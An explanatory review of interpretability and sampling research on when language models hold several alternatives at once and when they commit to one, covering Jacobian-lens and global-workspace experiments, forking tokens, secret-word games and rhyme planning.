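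The parser results didn't support this explanation. Dropping readings increased the delay predicted from surprisal, but the prediction stayed far below the human delay even when the researchers removed every parse with the correct reading. A low surprisal on "remained" is therefore weak evidence that a language model had kept the correct reading.

### Representing two readings without noticing the ambiguity

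People often keep the wrong reading of a garden-path sentence after it ends. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", they often say that the boy fed the chicken, when in fact somebody fed it to him. Hanna and Mueller asked models yes-or-no questions about such sentences to test whether the models reuse the grammatical latents that were active during the sentence.

Pythia-70M scored 50%, no better than chance, and often gave the same answer to every question. Gemma-2-2B answered 83% correctly for sentences like the guitarist example and 71% for those like the politician example, but it hardly used the earlier latents. There was only 0% and 0.2% overlap between the latents that mattered for its answers and those that had mattered for its predictions, and altering the earlier ones barely changed its accuracy. The most influential latents in the question task had no connection with either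 reading. Many promoted "yes" or "no", and some of those were normally active on phrases such as "Of course".

Gemma therefore didn't seem to repair its first analysis of the sentence, and the researchers found no sign that it built a new one. They may have missed latents that do this. Still, two readings can influence the next word even when a later answer depends on neither.

Hanna and Mueller also distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A subject latent and an object latent can both be active on "the bill" without anything in the network representing the fact that the two roles exclude each other. It is unknown whether models have a mechanism for recognising ambiguity. A latent that was active on many kinds of ambiguous sentences, but not on their unambiguous versions, would be evidence that they do.

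A model can also fail to form the second reading at all. Its prediction after the ambiguous words may look the same as if it had formed that reading and then dropped it, so researchers have to check earlier positions. If a probe finds the second reading at an earlier word but not at later ones, the model may have dropped it. If no probe finds it at any word, the model may never have formed it, or the probes may not be good enough to detect it.

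### Word meanings across layers

Some of the clearest evidence on how a model separates a word's meanings comes from comparing the word in two different contexts. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) makes this comparison in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. It uses about 160 sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bear", and about 90 for words that have gained a related meaning, such as "mouse".

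In all three models, the angle between the word's two internal vectors was largest in the middle layers and then shrank. But the next-token predictions, computed at each layer with the logit lens, differed most in the final layers.

The two meanings can stay distinct even as their vectors grow more similar. Suppose a middle layer represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and later layers add 9 to the first coordinate of each. The new vectors, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. They still differ by 2 in the second coordinate, so a later step that uses only that coordinate gets the same information as before.

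Scott and colleagues also swapped the word's vectors between the two sentences and found that the differences in the late layers determine the output. But when the model predicts the next token from the swapped word's position, a swap at the last layer must change the output, because the output depends only on that vector. The researchers kept only sentence pairs with clearly different next-token predictions, which guarantees some difference at the last layer but not the pattern across the layers.

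In some of their example sentences, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the clue comes after the ambiguous word, so the vectors at "bank" are identical. In "The grizzly bear" and "She couldn't bear", the clue comes first, but "bear" is a noun in the first and a verb in the second, which could account for part of the distance between the two vectors.

The layer at which a word's meanings separate depends on the model and the measure. Scott and colleagues cite Ma and collaborators, who found that the best layer for separating word meanings differed between model families. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that sparse autoencoder latents distinguished meanings better from around the sixth layer onward.

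These experiments compare contexts that point to different meanings, so they can't show whether a model keeps both meanings of "bank" open in "She walked to the bank". Testing that would take probes and interventions on sentences that don't indicate which meaning is intended.

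## Do the layers of one forward pass settle on a single answer?

The layers of a forward pass usually narrow many possible next tokens to a few, and on easy text to one. But the pass outputs a probability for every token, and when several continuations are plausible, a good model still rates several of them as likely. Some internal choices become almost all-or-none in the middle layers. The best evidence comes from artificial inputs, and it concerns which word the model takes an input to be, rather than which word it predicts next.

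### Three ways to read an unfinished prediction

To watch an answer form, researchers need to turn an intermediate vector into words. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an earlier layer's output, skipping the layers in between. It therefore works only if the earlier layer's output is already in the same coordinates as the last layer's.

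Suppose an early layer stores "spider" in the first coordinate and a later layer moves it to the second. The unembedding matrix reads the first coordinate as "the" and the second as "spider". At the early layer, the logit lens therefore shows "the", even though the model already stores "spider" there.

Two later methods add a correction. Belrose and collaborators introduced the tuned lens in 2023, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens.

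| Lens | Distribution at layer $\ell$ | Source of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\mathrm{softmax}(U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)}))$ | No correction |
| Tuned | $\mathrm{softmax}(U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell))$ | Training $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian | $\mathrm{softmax}(U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{(\ell)}))$ | Averaging the effect of small changes in $h^{(\ell)}$ on the final vector |

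The matrix of the Jacobian lens is an average derivative:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average runs over a thousand texts, all positions $t$ in them, and the same or later positions $t'$. In the spider example, $J_\ell$ would move the value of the first coordinate to the second, where the unembedding matrix reads it. Because the average includes later positions, the lens shows words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce at some point, even if they don't fit as the next word.

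Different lenses can give different results for when a model reaches its answer. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through. For one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" until layer 58, and then Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

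An answer can be predictable from a model's internal state long before the model has computed it. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it probably inferred the colour from early clues, which made the model appear to settle on the colour before working out the planet. Of the three lenses, it was the best at predicting the final output from any layer, but the Jacobian lens was better at finding the intermediate steps. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate step also changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses.

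### A prompt about spiders

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, follows the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. In the lower layers it examines, the logit lens gives tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, while the logit lens still shows no sign of the animal. Words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", replace it at layer 25.

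"Spiders" is a step towards "eight" and wouldn't make sense as the next word here, so its replacement by later words doesn't mean that it and they were alternative answers.

When the top word changes from layer to layer, the model can be working through the steps of a calculation rather than replacing one answer with another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens in the first third of the layers. They then rose together and separated around layer 71. The number 21 ranked first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers. Experiments that replaced activations confirmed that the model used the numbers at these depths.

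### From common words to specific ones

On ordinary text, the early readouts are mostly common words, which later layers usually replace. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to find the top-ranked next token at every layer of four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the last layer. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early predictions. When the first layer's prediction was outside the thousand most frequent tokens, the final prediction almost always differed from it.

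Predictions of function words and punctuation settled in earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. In factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers, presumably because it narrows down the rest the most. The idea that layers build up a result gradually predates these lenses. *The Ignition Index* (2026) credits Tenney and collaborators with finding such a build-up in 2019 using linear probes.

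The common words that dominate the early layers' readouts may come from the lens as much as from the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens almost entirely through $b_\ell$, a constant that is the same for every input. If that constant favours common tokens, the lens would rank "the" or "of" first whatever the vector contained. Gupta and colleagues ran their own checks on the tuned lens and studied different models, so this objection isn't decisive. But their figures would look much the same whether the common words came from the model or the lens.

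In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on multiple-choice questions with the answers A, B, C and D, the four letters usually rose to the top of the lens's ranking in the first half of the model, and the lead then kept changing between them. The researchers also ran a check that doesn't depend on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position of another task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

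By about the middle of the model, then, the vector has fixed the kind of answer, and the choice between the answers comes later. Four mutually exclusive answers lead the ranking while that choice is still open, which suggests, but does not establish, a superposition of alternatives on a fairly ordinary prompt. A state that encoded only "answer with a letter" would also put all four on top, without containing anything about the merits of each. The ranks are also averages over many questions, which can hide what happens in any one of them.

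### Falling entropy with the choice still open

Even when a lens reads every layer correctly, entropy can fall steadily without the layers settling on one answer. An even distribution over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has an entropy of about 18 bits. If the layers reduce this to an even split between two tokens, the entropy falls to 1 bit. On a graph this looks like nearly complete resolution, but the two remaining tokens are still equally likely.

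A low average entropy at the last layer is no better as evidence. If nine tokens in ten are easy to predict, with an entropy of 0.2 bits each, and the tenth is open, with 4 bits, the average is 0.58 bits. That figure describes neither the easy positions nor the open one. Most text consists of easy positions, such as the second half of a name or the "of" after "instead", so a low average doesn't show whether the model resolves real ambiguities.

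A language model also has a reason to leave open choices open. In training on text, its loss at each position is the surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, of the token that actually came next. If two continuations are equally common after some text, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that commits, with 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other, does much worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-\log_2 0.99) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\log_2 0.01) \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

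The loss is lowest when the model is well calibrated, which means that tokens it gives a probability of 0.3 follow about 30% of the time. After "My sister has always wanted to visit", such a model should spread its probability over many places. Like the ideal predictor with two coins, it never has to choose one. Lowering the temperature would sharpen the distribution, but only after the forward pass is over. The argument is weaker for models that developers later train with rewards for good answers, because those rewards needn't favour accurate probabilities.

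When a text could plausibly continue in several ways, the last layer's distribution should spread across several tokens, and narrowing to one would be an error. A spread-out distribution therefore isn't a sign that the model failed to finish.

### What the middle layers hold

The Jacobian lens gives one direction in the residual stream for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a vector as closely as they can by adding a few of these directions with nonnegative weights, and call the result the vector's J-space component. In Sonnet, this component has meaningful content from about layer 38 to 92. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next token.

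Gurnee and colleagues compare this middle band to the global workspace in neuroscience, a shared channel of limited capacity that many specialised processes can draw on. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters this channel. The comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

The J-space sometimes contains rival answers. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. Across fourteen such categories, the ranking of ten candidates in the lens correlated with the ranking of their final logits, so the runners-up were also present, at different strengths. When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space, the model answered "Rugby".

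In another test, the model had to count the characters in a line silently. For a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A line can't have two lengths, so this might be a superposition of alternatives. It might equally be interference, if the directions for these numbers overlap and "forty" raises the scores of nearby numbers. Related words also appear together when they aren't competing answers. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine".

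A word can also be present in the middle layers because the model uses it to avoid giving that word as its answer. One prompt included a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Across 63 prompts of this type, removing the implied concept (here, France) from layers 38 to 54 made the model give the forbidden answer roughly five times as often. The same removal hardly affected its ability to name the concept when asked to.

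The J-space has limited capacity, though the number depends on what one counts. About 25 directions are typically active at once, a figure Gurnee and colleagues found by adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. Many of the 25 can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time anywhere in the middle band, and one or two in a single layer. When the list had 80 words from one category, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few. This is better explained by the model representing the category than by it remembering 80 words.

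### How much these concepts control the output

The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the activations' variance, but it has a large effect on what the model does. It produced most of the effect in the swapping experiment mentioned earlier.

Exchanging the direction for an intermediate step can also change the answer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts with a similar hidden step, the exchange produced the matching answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers directly, so it is unlikely that the direction for "spider" simply included part of the direction for "8".

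Other results were less consistent. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges succeeded in only 76 at normal strength and 101 at double strength. They worked almost perfectly for facts about countries but never worked for numbers at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

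In the experiment most relevant to commitment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Spanish no longer affected the first two answers, yet it still fully controlled the continuation. A claim that a model has committed to one alternative by some layer therefore has to specify the output in question. Even when a lens shows only one alternative, the other may still influence other outputs.

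### Does one alternative take over abruptly?

Workspace theory predicts something stronger than gradual narrowing. When a stimulus enters the workspace in the brain, activity is supposed to switch suddenly to one interpretation, a process called ignition. Responses to a stimulus right at the threshold should therefore mostly be either full or nearly absent.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar with blended inputs. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the vector at that position had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A:

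$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

If a layer only passed the mixture on, $s$ would rise steadily with $\alpha$, as it roughly did in the early layers. From about layer 38 onward, $s$ stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. This measurement doesn't use a lens, so lens error can't explain the jump.

The researchers also looked at the mixture that was most balanced on average for each pair. In the early layers, the values of $s$ clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the values for the J-space component had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1. Many of the values for the rest of the vector were still near 0.5 then, and they split somewhat later.

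This is strong evidence that layers can turn a mixture into one alternative, but ordinary ambiguity is a different case. Every position in the training text held exactly one token, so pulling an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar word is usually right. There doesn't have to be a single right answer for the next word, or for the meaning of a sentence with two readings. The model could firmly identify the input as one country and still end the pass with its probability spread over many continuations.

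The split into two groups also differs from the one in brain experiments, where the same stimulus can produce either response on different trials. A forward pass gives the same result every time, so the two groups in Sonnet must come from differences between the sentences and pairs, with some contexts pushing the result towards one country and some towards the other.

### The neuroscientists' response

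Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of workspace theory, initially wrote in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They proposed testing it with stimuli of graded strength and stimuli exactly at threshold. In a later note in the same commentary, they accept that, in the new analyses, the J-space moves quickly from an ambiguous input to an all-or-none representation. Gurnee and colleagues are slightly more cautious about their own result, describing the effects as similar to ignition and leaving open whether competition for the J-space resembles the sharp competition in the brain.

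The remaining disagreements are mostly about how close the analogy is. Dehaene and Naccache objected that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. They accept the later finding of a few coherent ideas but still doubt that the limits are comparable. They also see a key difference in the model's lack of recurrent activity, in which later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a long stack of layers might serve the same function, and Dehaene and Naccache partly accept this in their commentary.

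Some contents of a model's internal state compete for space more than others. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while holding two things in its internal state. Two concepts appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict (0.46, against 0.53 in a control). A concept and the result of a calculation rarely did (0.09, against 0.29), and the result reached the top five in 72% of trials instead of 95%. This is competition between tasks that the model can perform one after the other, which differs from competition between two answers that can't both be right. A model might show one kind without the other.

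None of this is independent confirmation yet. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company invited the commentary, and Dehaene and Naccache developed it in discussions with the research team. The team then ran further experiments that partly answered their questions. The tests used Anthropic's own models. *The Ignition Index* proposes a measure of ignition for comparing transformers with other architectures, which researchers could use to look for the same abrupt switch elsewhere.

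## When does ordinary text generation commit to one outcome?

Ordinary text generation commits to one token at a time, but the point at which the outcome of a whole response is decided varies. Some outcomes are nearly certain before the first word. Others depend on a single token in the middle, or stay open until the model writes the final answer.

### What a single draw decides

Suppose a story begins "Billy woke up in a", and the model gives "hotel" a logit of 2, "spaceship" 1.5 and "field" 0. Sampling divides the logits by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between them.

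| Temperature | "hotel" | "spaceship" | "field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |

Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability. Lowering it makes the top token more likely to be sampled, and near zero the result is the same as greedy decoding. At temperature 1, 43% of draws give something other than "hotel".

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the possible next tokens as a superposition and write that "to sample a token is to collapse this superposition to a single token". Sampling fixes the next token, but the story may still be able to continue in several ways.

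How much it settles depends on where each word leads. Suppose 90% of the stories that continue from "hotel" are about a holiday, compared with 5% of those from "spaceship" and 50% of those from "field". Before the draw at temperature 1, the chance of a holiday story is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each word:

$$0.57 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.05 + 0.08 \times 0.5 \approx 0.57$$

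After the draw, the probability of a holiday story is 0.9, 0.05 or 0.5, depending on which word was drawn. Once "hotel" is in the text, it affects every later prediction. But if all three words led to holiday stories equally often, the draw would leave the outcome as uncertain as before.

### Finding the tokens where answers fork

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, which are tokens that lead to a very different outcome if replaced with another likely token. They first had GPT-3.5 answer a question by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation.

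For each position $t$, this gives a distribution over final answers, which is the same kind of average as in the story about Billy:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\, o_{t,w}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at that position, and $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers among the continuations that start with $w$. To find sudden changes, the researchers measured the distance between $o_t$ and the distribution at the start, $o_0$, and fitted a statistical model that divides the curve into straight segments separated by jumps, called change points. They counted an answer as having a fork if the model assigned a probability of at least 90% to there being one or more change points.

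Reducing each distribution to its distance from the starting distribution can hide a fork, where the likely answer changes. If three answers start out equally likely, putting all the probability on the first gives the same distance as putting it all on the second. A switch between those two answers would therefore leave the distance curve flat.

The researchers applied the method to seven tasks, with 30 questions in most of them.

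| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Answers with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after people flip it or leave it | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story that leads to one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8k | Solve a maths word problem | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve a multiple-choice maths problem | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by combining several facts | 32% |
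| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice question from an academic subject | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

Most answers without a change point had one likely outcome throughout. On the coin questions, GPT-3.5's final answer was almost certain from the first token, although it went on to write several sentences of reasoning. On LastLetter, many answers stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final letters, so a change point there means only that the answer wasn't settled earlier.

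One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. Nearly all continuations from then on gave Sara as the answer. The model then wrote, falsely, that she had appeared in the film in question. No answer had much more than 40% confidence at the start, but the final answer had close to 100% by the end.

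In a physics question, the model's equation came to 8.9, the correct answer. For the first digit of the written result, the model gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. Greedy decoding chose 9, and the answer became 9.8.

These forks were at words and digits that obviously matter, but others were at punctuation and even spaces. In a problem about electricity use, one fork was at an opening parenthesis, the kind that introduces an optional unit such as "(kWh)". With the parenthesis, the most likely final answer was $3,528, and with another token it was $504. The first figure is seven times the second, so the parenthesis may have coincided with multiplying by the seven days of the week. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through.

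Many of the clearest change points were at high-probability tokens, so forks didn't occur only where an unlikely token changed the direction of the text.

Change points show only the forks that affect the greedy answer, so the researchers also estimated the chance that a sampled answer would avoid every token leading to a very different outcome. The average chance ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on AQuA, and was 20% even on CoinFlip. Each such token may be unlikely, but a long answer has many points where one could be sampled.

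### How much of the movement is noise

With only 30 continuations per token, some of the apparent movement is sampling error. If the true split between two answers is even, the estimate from 30 samples is typically off by about 9 percentage points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09$$

With 1,000 samples, the error falls to about 1.6 points. The switch from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara is far too large to be noise, but a change of a few points between neighbouring tokens could be noise.

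In August 2026, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues tested this in *Forking Fast* on two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model trained to write out long working before it answers. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 samples per alternative token, resampling Llama at every token and DeepSeek at every sentence. This took 1.77 billion tokens.

With more samples, the curves became smooth almost everywhere but kept sharp jumps at a few positions. The difference between repeated estimates shrank at almost exactly the rate expected from sampling error alone. Most tokens in these answers therefore hardly affect the outcome, and the small fluctuations in analyses that use fewer samples are mostly noise.

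This makes it possible to use fewer samples. The *Forking Fast* method first detects change points, then averages neighbouring positions, but never across a change point. With Llama sampled at every fourth token, smoothing had the same effect as taking 5 times as many samples when there were 5 per position, and 3.3 times as many when there were 30. It made no difference at 100 per position. The gains for DeepSeek were similar. Combining wider spacing with smoothing cut the total computation to about an eighth, with a small increase in error.

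On the 21 questions with the largest forks, which are the most relevant to commitment, smoothing was slightly worse than using the raw samples, and sampling only every 16 tokens blurred forks badly. Both models have 8 billion parameters and the answers were short, so the pattern may differ in large models that reason at length. According to the paper, an AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

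### Twenty questions without an object

Forking tokens show that an outcome can be open until the model writes a particular word. But a model might make a choice that it never writes down. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in a game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it from yes-or-no answers.

In twenty questions, an honest player picks an object and keeps it. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot that has agreed to "think of an object" only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. Each answer rules out some objects, and the rest remain possible until the chatbot names one. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares the chatbot's behavior to a version of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the object emerges from the questions.

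Shanahan and colleagues test whether a chatbot has committed to an object by asking it to reveal the object and then regenerating the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, which couldn't happen if it had fixed one at the start. The test requires sampling, since greedy decoding would return the same object each time. Shanahan and colleagues also note that the chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in hidden text, or in coded form in the visible conversation.

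Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn the argument into a proof. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, "jazz" and "fuzzy", and the player asks whether the word contains an F. The chatbot must answer no if its word is "jazz" and yes if it is "fuzzy". But if its reply depends only on the visible conversation, the probabilities of yes and no are the same in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

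The proof rules out a chatbot remembering which of several secrets it picked, but not one that always picks the same secret after the same opening. A chatbot that always played "jazz" would be perfectly consistent, and the player couldn't deduce the word from the rules of the game. Because a forward pass is deterministic, a model could in principle arrive at the same secret on every turn without storing it anywhere. Experiments would have to show whether models do this.

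Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model had committed to a secret word in Hangman by running a game for four turns and then splitting it into separate copies. In one copy, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked about five words that fitted the game so far, including the one the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to say yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. The four models, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, passed in 2–12% of games. When the program kept the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, the models passed in 82–98%.

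The same models failed in different ways. The smallest usually denied every word, including its own, while a larger one often confirmed several. In a second game, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, keeping the private reasoning helped three of the four models substantially but hardly helped Qwen3 32B, which often gave the illness away.

### Hidden numbers and drifting targets

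In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test on 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has committed to one number and answers truthfully, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the sum was below 0.05, which means they answered "no" almost every time.

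A sum near 1 doesn't prove there is a hidden number either. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.09, but its sum was 2.18 when the range was changed to 1 to 3, and 0.08 when it was changed to 1 to 20. The model answered yes to 7 in about 60% of trials and to 6 in 20%. At a temperature of 0.1, it answered yes to 7 in about 90% of trials and almost never to any other number.

That last result looks more like evidence of a fixed number than the first does, and the design can't fully rule one out. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so the model's internal vectors up to that point were the same too. If they encoded a number, it would be the same number each time, and 7 is a likely candidate because people also favour it. But the model would give the same result if it had encoded no number and was just more likely to answer "yes" for 7 than for any other number.

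Asking models directly for the secret avoids their tendency to say no. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten candidates and had them secretly choose one. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation, asked which candidate the model had selected, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the game. With named objects as candidates, the four models without extra reasoning changed their selection in 11–38% of turns. Every game had at least one change.

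These four models ran at temperature 0, so the changes came mostly from the new questions and answers rather than random sampling. Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in an internal goal, but the models may equally have had no such goal and picked an object each time someone asked for it. Under both interpretations, the first selection didn't determine the object for the rest of the game.

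Fine-tuning made the model's selections steadier, but they still changed. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave when they first asked. In the number version of the game, changes fell from 37% of turns to 14%, but 95% of games still had at least one change.

A network may still be able to hold a word it doesn't write. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues about a different secret word without writing it. Using only the formatting tokens that open each reply, it compared each version's activations with the untuned model's at the same positions. For 17 of the 21 versions, the secret word was among the top four words for at least one region of activations that appeared only after the training. But the training had fixed the word in the weights, so the model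 didn't have to choose one during the conversation and remember it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In rhyming verse, choosing the last word of a line early helps a model, because the rest of the line has to lead up to it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

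When the researchers suppressed the latents for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated the latents for "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". The whole line changed to fit the new ending, so these latents influenced the earlier words as well as the last one.

This is a superposition of alternatives in an ordinary model with an ordinary prompt. It also contradicts the claim that language models never select a word before writing it. But the model had not lost the alternative to its favored ending, since both candidates were active together and removing the stronger one was enough to bring out the other.

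The rhyme is also compatible with the argument about twenty questions. The first line limits the possible endings to a few words, and the model has to keep its choice for only one line. In the game, almost any object would do, and the model would have to keep its choice through many turns that never mention it. A plan that helps with the next few words also lowers the model's loss in training, whereas an object that affects nothing until someone asks about it may be of little use.

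Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how early a simpler choice settles. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write five lines ending in a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how strongly the model would favour each verdict if it had to give one immediately:

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

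The preference counted as settled once it matched the eventual verdict with a $\delta$ of at least 2 in either direction (a probability of at least 88%) and never switched afterwards. In the main version of the task, this happened on average 17 tokens before the verdict, which came at about the 43rd token. On a task that compared two sums, it happened 31 tokens before the verdict. The preference matched what the model was going to write even when that was wrong, and in eight cases it settled early on a wrong answer.

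An early preference isn't necessarily a hidden decision. If one of the five lines already states the sum, the verdict follows from the text, and the remaining tokens only complete the required format. The causal evidence is also weaker than for the rhymes. When Zhang and colleagues altered the model's activations, $\delta$ moved as intended, but the written verdict didn't reliably change. By the standard of commitment used here, it is therefore unclear whether the measured preference determined the answer.

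### Going back on a written answer

A program doesn't normally delete tokens it has sampled, but the model can write later tokens that contradict them.

Huang and colleagues measured this with a long yes-or-no game about the size, weight and other properties of a secret object. GPT-4o got through 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. This rose to only 21% when the researchers told it the object at every step, and to 27.5% when they also gave it a correct ranking of all the objects. Since most games ended in a contradiction even when the model was told the object, contradictions in such a game are poor evidence that the model had no object in mind.

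A model can also revise an answer explicitly. In one maths problem from the forking experiments, a farmer with 45 goats on one farm sold 20 and had 25 left. GPT-3.5 wrote that −45 were left. It then wrote that a negative number of goats was impossible and changed the figure to 0, without correcting the mistake that had produced −45.

Reasoning models often revise earlier steps, and training affects whether the revision helps. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve maths problems and then try to correct its solutions without being told whether they were right. Before self-correction training, the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 16% of problems and a wrong answer with a right one on about 5%. After training, the figures were about 1% and 6%.

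A written answer is therefore a commitment only if nothing later overturns it. Zhang and colleagues' definition requires that the preference never switches again before the verdict, which they can check only after the model has written the verdict. Before then, an observer can sample continuations to estimate how likely a reversal is, but can't rule one out.

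## Does a pretrained model keep a blend of words blended?

A pretrained model usually doesn't keep the words blended. When it receives a weighted blend instead of a single word, it mostly continues as if it had received only the word with the largest weight. But in some of the main experiments behind this claim, the blends were already close to a single word, so there was little blending to remove. Tests with deliberately balanced blends give better evidence.

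These experiments use forced superposition on models that never met a blend in training, so they don't describe ordinary decoding.

### How Soft Thinking works

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed skipping the random draw while a model reasons. Instead of choosing one token, the program feeds back a soft token, which is the average of the token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities:

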